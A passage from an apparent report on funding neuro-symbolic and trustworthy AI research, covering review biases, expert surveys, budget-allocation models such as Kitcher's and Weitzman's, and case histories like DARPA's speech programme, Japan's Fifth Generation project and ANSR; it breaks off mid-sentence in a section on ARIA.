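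The search explains part of this imbalance. At least four of the ten search terms for trustworthiness were variants of "explainable" or "understandable", while fairness, privacy and safety had one each. The reviewers also excluded papers mainly about robustness, and therefore much of the work on reliability, because they found robustness hard to separate from ordinary performance.

The review *Responsible Reasoning* uses a different rule, covering only papers with enough technical detail, pseudocode or source code for someone to build the method. Of the 24 neuro-symbolic papers in its breakdown, 11 were about explainability and 7 about robustness or safety. Safety looks like a substantial topic in this review but a negligible one in the other, mostly because the two have different rules for counting papers.

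Mättas and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Colelough and Regli that included only papers with available code. Of 1,428 papers, 167 met all the review's criteria. About 28 per cent of those dealt with explainability or trustworthiness, and 5 per cent with meta-cognition, a system's ability to monitor and adjust its own reasoning. Requiring code makes results easier to check, but it favours universities over companies that keep their software private. It also does not ensure that anyone has rerun the code, and Mättas and colleagues note that results can be difficult to reproduce even when researchers share their software.

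Although many papers study interpretability, the systems may still be hard to understand. Zhang and Sheng (2024) rated most of the systems they reviewed low or medium-low on explainability in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*. Michel–Delétie and Sarker point to only five papers that tested explanations on users. In eight of the 34 papers they classified in detail, the system generates its explanation separately from its decision, so the explanation may not give the real reasons. They also cite a study in which people working with an AI decided faster but less accurately when it gave explanations.

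### Biases that a review inherits

Even a perfect search finds only what researchers have published. Suppose 100 teams each add a symbolic component that has no real effect. Their measured changes in accuracy vary by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If teams publish only gains above 3 points, about 16 papers appear, and their average gain is about 4.6 points. A reviewer who reads all 16 will see consistent evidence that the component helps, even though it has no effect.

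In medicine, reviewers look for publication bias by checking whether small trials report larger effects than big ones. The check needs results on a common scale, and neuro-symbolic papers use too many different tasks and measures for that. As a result, nobody has a good estimate of how large the bias is in this field.

Weak baselines are easier to detect. Delvecchio and colleagues found that papers report substantially different scores for the same neural baselines on WN18RR, a test of filling gaps in a network of word meanings. A new method can therefore look better or worse depending on which score its developers compare it with. Delvecchio and colleagues also found that, on real-world tasks, one neuro-symbolic method was well ahead at extracting relations from one set of documents, but others trailed neural systems at checking factual claims and detecting misinformation.

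This is less flattering than Michel–Delétie and Sarker's review, where a large share of the papers claimed the best results yet on their task. The researchers made those claims about their own work, and the baselines date from 2022 or earlier. Michel–Delétie and Sarker regret in their cover letter to the journal that the review is not quite up to date.

A result can also become outdated without its tag changing. In the tax-law experiment described earlier, a solver helped GPT-4o a great deal with tax amounts but helped Gemini 3 Pro only slightly, and both results count as "measured". Several prominent entries in the reliability table by Mättas and colleagues, including semantic loss, DeepProbLog and the original work on shields, date from 2018 or earlier, when neural baselines were far weaker than they are today.

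Most of the reviewers work in the field they are assessing. The reviews by Mättas and colleagues and by Michel–Delétie and Sarker both appeared in the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*. Specialists are better at recognising a disguised shortcut or an inflated guarantee, but they have a stake in the field's reputation. Michel–Delétie and Sarker "strongly recommend" exploring neuro-symbolic strategies, based largely on performance claims in the papers they reviewed. Mättas and colleagues are more sceptical, and treat the popular idea that neuro-symbolic AI will cure hallucination as motivation for research rather than as evidence. A funder who commissions a review could pair a specialist with someone who builds neural systems and would know which baselines are current.

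### What AI researchers expect

According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 experienced researchers wrote a report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Another 475 researchers answered the society's survey, about two thirds of whom worked in universities.

AAAI (2025) reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. More than 60 per cent thought that human-level reasoning would need a large contribution from symbolic methods. These answers fit Belle and Marcus's view that scaling is not enough.

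Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presents the survey as a judgment on the whole direction of research, which is broader than what the survey asked. "Current approaches" could mean a language model alone, or one that already writes code and calls a proof checker. Someone who doubts that scaling will produce general intelligence may still think scaling is the best way to make a reliable medical assistant. The respondents also answered before the 2026 advances in mathematics, planning and puzzle solving.

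The size of the sample gives less reassurance than it seems to, because researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments. If the errors of any two respondents have correlation ρ, then n opinions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 475 respondents and a correlation of only 0.2, that is about five. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but even a modest one removes most of the benefit of asking more people.

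### Ranking research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked questions closer to those a funder would ask. With the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they surveyed 53 experts from universities, companies and civil society about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Experts scored areas from 1 to 5 on importance (how likely the work was to significantly reduce harm from AI) and on tractability (whether $10 million could bring significant progress).

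Areas near the top of the ranking included how new abilities emerge as models grow, tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, tests for deception, and monitoring AI agents. Almost every expert named at least one area as both important and tractable.

Separating importance from tractability is helpful, because $10 million may achieve nothing on a vital problem. The exact order of the areas is less reliable, because O'Brien and colleagues encouraged experts to rate only areas they knew personally, so different people scored different areas. This avoids uninformed guesses, but people tend to work on subjects they already consider promising, so an area with a few enthusiastic specialists could outrank one with many sceptical specialists.

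The number of ratings per area also matters. If each expert had rated 20 areas, each area would have had about ten ratings on average. If the experts' ratings of an area had a standard deviation of one point, its mean score would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way, which could change the rank of many of the 105 areas.

A ranking of problems also does not show which method to use on them. Engineers could monitor AI agents with a second neural network, a set of formal rules, or both, and a high score for monitoring supports all three options equally.

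Expert opinion is most useful where it draws on direct experience. Researchers know which problems lack data, which tools keep breaking, and what a team could do with a given sum. Marra and colleagues, writing after a workshop of neuro-symbolic researchers, advise universities against competing directly with industry to build the next popular application, because companies have far more data and computing power. A funder can check that advice against known budgets, but a forecast that symbolic methods will prove essential is much harder to check unless the expert names a test, a neural baseline and a date.

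## Models of how to divide a research budget

Even with expert forecasts and rankings, a funder must still decide how to divide money among several approaches, any of which may fail. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem since the 1950s with small mathematical models. These models are useful for finding out which facts about the approaches would change the best division, though real probabilities and costs are never known precisely enough for a model to set the budget.

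### When the second-best approach deserves money

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and all agree that X-rays are more promising. Choosing X-rays is sensible for each chemist, but if they all do so, the result is poor for the community, because nobody builds models and models might be the only way to find the structure.

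Kitcher supposes that a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly the probability approaches p as workers are added. Each extra worker raises the probability of success by less than the one before.

The same formula applies to money. Suppose a funder has 10 units to spend, and an approach that receives x units succeeds with probability q(1 − e^(−x/5)), where q is 0.5 for approach A and 0.2 for approach B. The funder needs only one approach to succeed, and the two outcomes are independent.

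- With everything on A, the chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−2)) = 0.43.
- With 5 units each, A succeeds with probability 0.316 and B with probability 0.126. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.684 × 0.874 = 0.40.
- With 8 units on A and 2 on B, the probabilities are 0.399 and 0.066, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.601 × 0.934 = 0.44.

The tenth unit spent on A raises the chance of success by only 0.015. Spent on B instead, it gives B a 0.036 chance of success, but that matters only if A fails, so the unit is worth about 0.021. Moving a little money to B therefore helps, but the gain over backing A alone is under one percentage point, and an equal split does worse than backing A alone. Diversification matters more with a larger budget, because further spending on A adds almost nothing. With 20 units, spending everything on A gives a 0.49 chance of success, while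 spending 13 on A and 7 on B gives 0.54.

Kitcher also asks how a community might reach a good division without anyone directing it. If the chemists care only about winning a prize, some will leave the crowded method for the neglected one, where they would share the prize with fewer people. Competition can therefore produce some of the division that a funder would otherwise have to arrange. When a few chemists are enough to bring a method close to its full chance of success, the chemists divide roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects. With prospects of 0.5 and 0.2, about seven in ten would use the better method.

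### Approaches that fail together

The example assumed independence, but research approaches often share an obstacle. Suppose an approach has a chance q of being able to work at all and, if it can work, a chance 1 − e^(−x/5) of being solved after x units of spending. The table gives the chance of success for three ways the prospects of A and B could be linked.

| Link between A and B | All on A | 8 on A, 2 on B | 5 on each |
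|---|---|---|---|
| At most one can work | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Independent | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| B can work only if A can | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Kitcher's calculation uses the assumption in the top row, which is the most favourable to diversity. He says dropping it would complicate the algebra but not change his conclusions qualitatively. That is true of independent approaches, but the bottom row shows that a strong enough link between approaches removes the case for B.

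If a legal solver, a medical solver and a planner all depend on language models formalising ordinary prose correctly, one persistent weakness in that step could make all three fail. A funder who supports all three is therefore less diversified than it may think. A method that works without formalisation would be a better hedge, even if its own prospects were somewhat worse.

When work on one approach also advances another, the best split shifts towards the approach that produces this spillover. Suppose half of every unit spent on B also counts as spending on A, perhaps because B's team builds a library of formal definitions that both teams use. If A and B are otherwise independent, an equal split now gives 0.47, compared with 0.46 for an 8 to 2 split and 0.43 for A alone. If the spillover runs from A to B instead, spending everything on A is best.

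### When to concentrate

The assumption that returns diminish from the first unit onwards may be wrong, because a new laboratory produces nothing until it has equipment and staff. If each approach in the independent example has a fixed cost of 2 units, funding A alone gives 0.40, and no division between A and B gives more than 0.35. With a budget of 20 units, the fixed costs matter less. Paying both leaves 16 units, and spending 11 on A and 5 on B gives 0.51, compared with 0.49 for A alone.

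Kitcher also considers critical mass, where progress is slow until a team reaches a certain size, then fast, then slow again as the team fills up. If a full team needs no more than half of the available workers, the community should fully staff both methods. If a full team needs all of them, everyone should work on the better method. In that case, with prospects of 0.5 and 0.2, dividing the workers equally would reduce the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.35.

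A community can also get stuck on one method when progress requires a critical mass of researchers. A single scientist who moves to a neglected method achieves nothing alone, so everybody stays with the popular one, even when there are enough scientists to fully staff both. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group to the neglected method. A funder can do the same with one large grant, whereas ten small grants to scattered researchers might all fail to create a critical mass.

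Weak projects are another reason to concentrate funding, so supporting many approaches is a poor goal in itself. In the independent example with 10 units and no fixed costs, B is worth funding only if its q is above about 0.12. If the funder instead divides the 10 units equally among A and four weak projects with a q of 0.05 each, the chance of at least one success falls to 0.22, half the chance from funding A alone.

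Urgency can favour either policy. Trying several approaches at once is faster than trying them in turn, if there is enough money to do each properly. With a fixed workforce, though, division delays whichever approach turns out to be right. Kitcher captures this in a model of two rival theories, one of which is true. Backing only the favourite yields a gain u₁ if it is true and an equal loss if it is false. Dividing the workers has a chance p of settling the question, for a smaller gain u₂. If both theories get enough workers for a fair trial, division is better when

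p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.4, p is 0.8, and u₂ is half of u₁. The left side is 0.4u₁ and the right side 0.2u₁, so the community should divide. If the delay cut u₂ to a fifth of u₁, the left side would be only 0.16u₁, and it should back the favourite.

### Building several prototypes

A funder can often support several approaches cheaply at first and choose among them later. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended that the US Air Force do this when it wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

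*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) re-examines the fighter aircraft example from Nelson's 1961 article. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds one or more prototypes at once, then finishes one, choosing a good design if it has any. The last column adds a cost of $1 million for each month of development.

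| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

Building two prototypes costs less and takes less time than building one, because the second reduces the chance of having to finish a bad design from 60 to 36 per cent. A third is worth building only because the time it saves is valuable.

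Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. If the air force stops at the first good design and builds at most three, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building in sequence beats building two prototypes at once only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

Mixing the two methods can do better still. In Scherer's calculations for projects with a 1 per cent chance of success, two rounds of projects were substantially more profitable than a single large round, but third and fourth rounds added little. He assumed that researchers learned nothing from the first round's failures, and the case for a second round is stronger if they do. A funder of AI research also has reason to hold some money back because a neural baseline can improve a great deal within a year.

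### What a test is worth

Nelson's prototypes are valuable because they can change which design the air force finishes. The same principle gives a value to any experiment.

Suppose exactly one of two approaches, A and B, works, and the funder can afford to develop only one in full. A has a 0.6 probability of working, so without a test the funder picks A and succeeds with probability 0.6. Suppose a test then identifies the right approach 80 per cent of the time, whichever it is.

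- The test favours A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The probability that A is right then rises to 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.86.
- It favours B with probability 0.44. The probability that B is right is then 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.73, so the funder switches.

A funder who follows the test result succeeds with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. The test adds 0.20 to the chance of success, so if success is worth $100 million, the funder should pay up to $20 million for the test.

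If A starts with a probability of 0.9, the same test is worth nothing, because the funder picks A whatever the result. Even when the test favours B, A is more likely to be right, by 0.18 to 0.08. In general, if A starts with probability p of at least one half and the test has accuracy a, the test adds a − p to the chance of success when a is greater than p, and nothing otherwise.

Several tests together can be useful even when one alone is not. If two independent tests, each 80 per cent accurate, both favour B, they overturn a prior of 0.9 against it, because the joint probability is then 0.064 for B and 0.036 for the alternative. Running both tests adds the difference, 0.028, to the chance of success. Tests that share a flaw, such as the same outdated baseline, add much less.

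Before paying for an experiment, a funder can therefore ask which results would change its allocation. If no result would, the experiment has no value for this decision, though it may still interest scientists. The calculation also assumes that the funder will act on an unwelcome result, as some programmes have done by stopping or redirecting work.

### Which approach to explore first

When a funder can explore approaches one at a time, the best one to start with may not be the one with the highest expected value. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the example of an organisation that wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one of two technologies.

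| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost | 15 | 20 |
| Time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |

The best plan starts with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and less risky. Alpha is also worth more when researched alone, at 55.5 against 19.7 for omega, with interest at 10 per cent per period. But if omega succeeds, the organisation never has to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. If the organisation starts with alpha and gets the lower saving of 55, it will want to try omega anyway.

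Weitzman's general solution applies to a set of closed boxes, each with its own cost, delay and range of rewards. The searcher first calculates each box's reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box with that reward as a fallback. The searcher should then open boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's about 56.

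If a box costs c to open and contains a reward R with probability p and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is R − c/p, assuming no delay. A box with a 50 per cent chance of 100 and a box with a 10 per cent chance of 500 have the same expected reward. If each costs 10 to open, their reservation prices are 80 and 400, so the searcher should open the second box first. If all the rewards are equal, the searcher should start with the box that has the highest probability of success per dollar.

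This is a good but limited argument for trying ambitious ideas early. In Weitzman's example, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9, a difference of less than 1 per cent. If the organisation could afford only one project, alpha would be far better. The rule also assumes that the boxes are independent, and that the searcher opens them one at a time and cannot abandon a project halfway. Weitzman expected that, if rewards were correlated, it would be better to start with a box that gives information about the others, but he found no simple rule for this. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that the best order can also change if the searcher may take a box without opening it, as an organisation does when it adopts a technology without testing it.

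### Lock-in to an early leader

In Weitzman's model, a box's contents stay the same until someone opens it, but a neglected technology may fall further behind because its rival improves with use. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, models two technologies competing for two kinds of adopters, who arrive in random order. Each adopter picks the technology that is better for them at that moment, and each adoption makes the chosen technology more useful to later adopters.

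Suppose half of the adopters are engineers, who get a benefit of 10 from A and 9 from B, and half are doctors, who get 5 from A and 9 from B. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.5 to its benefit. At first, engineers choose A and doctors choose B. But if A ever gets nine adoptions ahead, its lead gives doctors an extra 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, enough to make them switch, and everyone chooses A from then on. Engineers switch to B if it gets three adoptions ahead.

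The lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each arrival, so it eventually reaches one of these limits. A wins with probability 3 / (3 + 9), or one in four. Yet B is the better technology for the population as a whole, since one engineer and one doctor together get 18 from B and only 15 from A at equal levels of adoption. A can win without anyone making a mistake if a few extra engineers happen to arrive early.

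Reversing the outcome takes a steadily larger subsidy. When A is 29 adoptions ahead, the next doctor will choose B only for a subsidy of more than 10.5, and each further adoption of A adds 0.5 to that. The published version, Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, warns that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change a locked-in technological path. If returns diminish instead, the leading technology becomes less attractive as it spreads, and the two share the market.

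Neural networks probably have increasing returns, because each success attracts more specialised chips, software and trained researchers. Lock-in is therefore possible, but neural networks did not necessarily win by luck. In the example, the better technology still wins three times out of four, so a lead is some evidence of quality. Advocates of a neglected approach need separate evidence that it would do well with comparable support. With such evidence, a funder can keep a small community of researchers going at little cost, which is much easier than rebuilding one after its members have left.

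Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, a large funder can also wait, coordinate and plan ahead, so it can escape a lock-in that would trap individual researchers.

### Diversifying without probabilities

All the calculations so far need probabilities, and the experts who supply them may disagree completely. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes". The term fairly describes much of the argument over scaling and symbolic methods.

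Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, describes a fatal disease, "x-pox", that will infect everyone. There are two treatments, but only one works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, half are certain to live. Manski thinks either choice is defensible when everyone needs treatment at once. The case for dividing is much stronger if the disease comes in two waves, because the results of the first wave show which treatment to use in the second.

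To choose the proportions, Manski uses the minimax-regret criterion. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice available, and the planner minimises the largest regret that could occur. Suppose the familiar option is known to be worth W, and the new one is worth somewhere between L and U, with W in between. The share for the new option should be

(U − W) / (U − L)

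If the familiar option is worth 50 and the new one between 20 and 100, the new option gets 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, of the budget. If it turns out to be worth 100, the planner regrets the 37.5 per cent that stayed with the familiar option, a loss of 0.375 × 50 = 18.75. If it turns out to be worth 20, the loss is 0.625 × 30, which is also 18.75. Any other share would make one of these losses larger.

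The planner can repeat the calculation as results arrive. Manski gives the example of a summer programme that prepares pupils for high school. Pupils who don't attend it complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades. At first, the average for those who attend could be anything from 0 to 4, so the planner should assign 32.5 per cent of pupils to the programme. As each year's results narrow the range, the share rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 per cent. Each group of pupils gets the best division given current knowledge, and no group has to make a sacrifice to benefit later ones.

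The formula has two weaknesses when applied to research budgets. It depends heavily on the limits, so advocates can increase their share by exaggerating. If they persuade the planner that the new option could be worth 200 instead of 100, its share rises from 62.5 to 83 per cent. The formula also assumes that benefits grow in proportion to the share. This holds for x-pox patients, since each one who gets the right treatment survives, but half of a research team may discover nothing. Manski accepts part of this in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008), which makes an exception for large fixed costs.

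The step-by-step revision is more useful to a research funder than the formula. The revision requires a funder to write down the best and worst plausible results for an approach, then narrow that range with evidence. Some funders instead deal with their ignorance by drawing lots among good proposals.

### What public money adds

A public funder is rarely the only one paying. In the independent example with A and B, suppose companies already spend 20 units on A, which gives it a 0.49 chance of success. If a public funder adds 10 units to A, that chance rises by less than one percentage point. Spending the 10 units on B is a better use of public money, even though A is still the better approach, because it raises the chance that at least one approach succeeds by almost nine points, to 0.58.

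The contribution to A could be even smaller. If companies respond to a public grant by cutting their own spending by the same amount, the grant adds no money overall. A funder should therefore compare what would happen with and without the grant, and ask applicants who else would pay for the work.

Economic theory is of limited help in predicting what companies will neglect. Nelson argued in 1959 that firms invest less in research than would be best for society, although he later called this "market failure" approach a "disastrous way to think about the role of the state", according to the HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought. Scherer points out that society should usually support more parallel approaches than a single firm would, because other people share the benefits of a success. In the model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication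 is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but competing firms may duplicate too much. *The road not taken* finds instead that stronger competition makes firms try a wider variety of approaches and duplicate less.

A funder has to look at what companies already do. They pay for large neural networks, but they also develop some neuro-symbolic systems, including AlphaProof and Amazon's policy checker, so a project is not neglected just because it is neuro-symbolic. Public money is likely to add more where the benefits are hard for one company to capture. Examples include open libraries of formal definitions and trials that test a product with its symbolic part removed.

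## Case histories of research funders

A case history can't establish that a funder chose the best approach, because, unlike a model, it shows the result of only one way of dividing the budget. It is better evidence on narrower questions, such as whether a programme met its own targets and whether its tests could have shown that a rival approach was better.

### Speech recognition and shared tests

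In 1971 DARPA, then called ARPA, began a five-year programme to build machines that could understand connected speech. It cost about $15 million. Researchers had almost no experience with such systems, but a study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell set unusually exact targets. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of the sentences.

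ARPA funded several teams with different designs, including teams at Carnegie Mellon University and the companies BBN and SDC. In Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II, separate modules for sounds, words and grammar wrote hypotheses to a shared workspace, where other modules could build on them. Harpy, from the same university, combined the grammar and the pronunciation of every word into one large network in advance. To recognise a sentence, it followed only the most promising paths through the network.

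Harpy met the targets in 1976, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*. It understood about 95 per cent of its test sentences, compared with about 90 per cent for Hearsay-II, 44 per cent for BBN's system and 24 per cent for SDC's. But the three organisations that built these systems had worked on different tasks. Harpy's grammar allowed an average of 33 words at each point in a sentence, while BBN's allowed almost 200. For a six-word sentence, BBN's system therefore had to choose from roughly 40,000 times as many possibilities. ARPA had fixed the size of the vocabulary but not the difficulty of the grammar, so its targets could not show which design was best. ARPA did not fund a successor programme, and it funded little speech research until the mid-1980s.

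The approach that eventually won was statistical. Researchers at IBM, led by Frederick Jelinek, treated recognition as a calculation. Given a recording A, the system chooses the words W for which this product is largest:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that a person saying W would produce those sounds. The second is the probability that the person would say W at all. Suppose a caller to an airline names a city, and the sounds fit "Austin" slightly better than "Boston", with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04. If 30 per cent of callers ask for Boston and 10 per cent for Austin, the system chooses Boston, because 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.012 is greater than 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The first factor usually came from a hidden Markov model, which represents a word as a chain of unseen states that each produce different sounds with different probabilities. The system learns all these probabilities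 from recordings and text. Jelinek's colleague Robert Mercer said in 1985 that "there is no data like more data", and engineers can improve such a system by collecting more data instead of writing more rules.

When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the 1980s, it gave every team the same recordings to train on, and a government standards laboratory ran tests on new ones. The usual score was the word error rate:

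(S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. If someone says "show all ships in port" and the system writes "show ships in the port", it has dropped "all" and added "the", so the error rate is 2/5, or 40 per cent.

In the late 1980s, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx speech recogniser used hidden Markov models. On a shared task with a vocabulary of roughly 1,000 words, it recognised about 94 per cent of words from speakers it had not trained on. Statistical systems soon dominated such tests. By 1997 vocabularies exceeded 65,000 words, but commercial products had succeeded only in a few constrained applications (Lippmann 1997).

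The shared tests were only partly responsible for this change. Computers also became much faster, and IBM had developed its methods outside ARPA's programme. But the tests made it much harder for a team with handwritten rules to blame a low score on a harder task. They also made any approach that needed years of work before it scored well look like a failure in the meantime. A funder that followed the scores alone would have dropped neural networks, which trailed hidden Markov models for a long time before overtaking them around 2010.

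### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry took a much narrower approach in 1982 with its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason, converse and draw on large stores of knowledge. The ministry created a central institute, ICOT, and spent more than ¥50 billion over about a decade. From the start, ICOT based both the software and the hardware on logic programming.

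A logic program consists of facts and rules. For example, a program might have one rule that a parent is an ancestor, and another that a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor. Given the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's, the computer can apply the rules to conclude that Aiko is Chie's ancestor. Each application of a rule is one logical inference. ICOT wanted machines with many processors that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second, thousands of times more than computers of the time.

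The final prototypes reached the lower end of that range, but they did not hold the conversations the project had promised. They had almost no commercial use, partly because ordinary processors improved so quickly in the 1980s that companies had little reason to buy special hardware built for one style of programming. The target was also a poor measure of progress, since a computer can perform 100 million inferences per second without any useful rules to apply.

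The commitment to parallel machines even weakened the case for logic programming. Prolog, a logic programming language, automatically goes back and tries another rule when one fails. This is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors, so ICOT designed a language in which a program cannot go back once it has chosen a rule. Programmers then had to write any search themselves, and lost one of the main conveniences of logic programming.

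In 1982, neural networks lacked the data and computing power to do much better, so it is hard to fault Japan for not backing them. The project also trained many researchers and released its software freely. The stronger criticism is that ICOT had no serious rival inside the project, so when the assumptions behind the special hardware began to fail, there was no second team whose results could have justified moving the money.

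### DARPA's bet on hybrids

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, or ANSR, is the most direct public investment in neuro-symbolic AI as a route to trust. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), attributes several weaknesses of machine learning to two causes: systems cannot take in background knowledge, and they treat observations as unrelated when the same underlying process often produces them. DARPA hypothesised that hybrid systems able to acquire and reason with symbolic knowledge would cope better with new situations and provide evidence that they could be trusted. Alvaro Velasquez, who ran the programme, called the hybrid approach "the key to achieving this trust" in DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023).

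The call defines a system as trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

- It is robust to changes that are realistic in its domain and to deliberate attacks.
- An assurance framework supports it, by gathering and analysing different kinds of evidence about safety and risk.
- It is predictable with respect to a specification and to models of "fitness".

This covers more than accuracy but leaves out fairness, privacy and most of what the earlier sections called accountability. It suits the programme's test case, in which an aircraft surveys a crowded city without a remote pilot. A person marks the area of interest, and the system plans its route, classifies people as friendly, hostile or neutral, and builds a map for the troops. The aircraft would also carry "effects", a military term that includes weapons, and a person would supervise their use.

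DARPA planned three phases:

| Phase | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | Test separate abilities in simulation |
| 2 | 15 months | Combine them into a complete simulated mission |
| 3 | 15 months | Fly the mission in live exercises |

The first phase deliberately simplifies the problem. One experiment tests safe flying while assuming perfect perception, and another tests perception while a person guides the flying. This helps engineers find the source of a failure. But as the shield and the digit adder showed, a sound symbolic component can still fail when perception does, so the second phase is the first real test of the hypothesis.

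Two of the numerical targets are to improve tenfold on current baselines in measures of mission performance, and to lose less than 5 per cent of performance when evaluators change details such as the types of people and vehicles in a scene. DARPA's baseline was a remotely piloted aircraft with the best machine learning available, which DARPA expected to recognise objects with 60 per cent accuracy. If "tenfold" means a tenth of the errors, a hybrid would need 96 per cent accuracy. The second target is easy to meet on its own, because a system that performs equally badly in every scene loses nothing when the scene changes.

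Eight organisations, including Carnegie Mellon, the University of California, Berkeley, and the research institute SRI, were to develop the algorithms. Four of them also worked on methods of assurance. The company STR built the test missions, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory was to evaluate the others' work. The call describes the evaluator as a red team that tries to disprove claims of safety. The evaluator does not build the algorithms itself, and this separation is one of the programme's best features.

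Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* cites Pentagon documents that put the programme's budget at $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, about $47 million in all. It attributes the fall in 2026 to a budget reorganisation and, probably, to the programme nearing its end. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* puts SRI's share at $5.4 million.

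DARPA does not appear to have published an evaluation of ANSR. A report may still come, since the original schedule would end the third phase at about the start of 2027, but the first two phases should have produced results by now. Vanderbilt University, one of the eight developers, acknowledges on its project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, that nobody has substantiated the claimed advantages of neuro-symbolic AI in "convincing, scaled examples". *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025), which has no stated link to ANSR, also reports discouraging results. It compared systems built with Scallop, a neuro-symbolic programming tool, with fully neural ones. On many tasks, the depth of symbolic reasoning had little or no effect on measures of assurance.

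Even a good final result would not fully test the hypothesis, because the call required every algorithm to be a hybrid. Suppose a hybrid reaches 96 per cent accuracy in 2026, against the 60 per cent that DARPA projected in 2022. Some of the gain would come from general progress in neural networks, some from four years of funding and mission data, and some from the symbolic component. The evaluator can update the baseline, but no team has a reason to make it as strong as possible. A neural team with the same data, money and evaluator would have been a much better comparison, for perhaps an eighth of the cost of the algorithm work.

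DARPA's reason for leaving such a team out, as argued in the call, was that companies were already building ever larger networks, and that these did not suit military users with little data and limited computing power. Leaving the team out makes sense as a way to fund neglected work, but not as a way to find out whether hybrids are better.

DARPA has since started a similar programme. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) presents a two-year plan to put machine learning "on a logic-based (AR) footing", where AR means automated reasoning. Each approach must combine at least one kind of machine learning with at least one kind of automated reasoning in the first phase, and at least three kinds in total in the second.

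CLARA's targets are better suited to comparing approaches than ANSR's. A system must be fully verifiable, have an error rate no higher than the state of the art, and make more correct decisions than a conventionally built system, including on unusual cases. Each explanation must unfold into at most ten parts at a time. By the second phase, the system must learn a new task from less data than competing systems, and its training and running time must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. These targets would expose a method that becomes verifiable by giving less accurate answers. However, the developers help choose the state of the art against which their systems are measured, and DARPA launched CLARA before publishing any evaluation of ANSR.

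### How ARIA changed course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme also began with a method, but the agency later changed the plan substantially. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", a practical version of the guaranteed safe AI proposal. Advanced AI would help experts model a system such as a power grid, then train a controller for it and search for a proof that the controller was safe.

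A specification might limit the harm that the controller adds:

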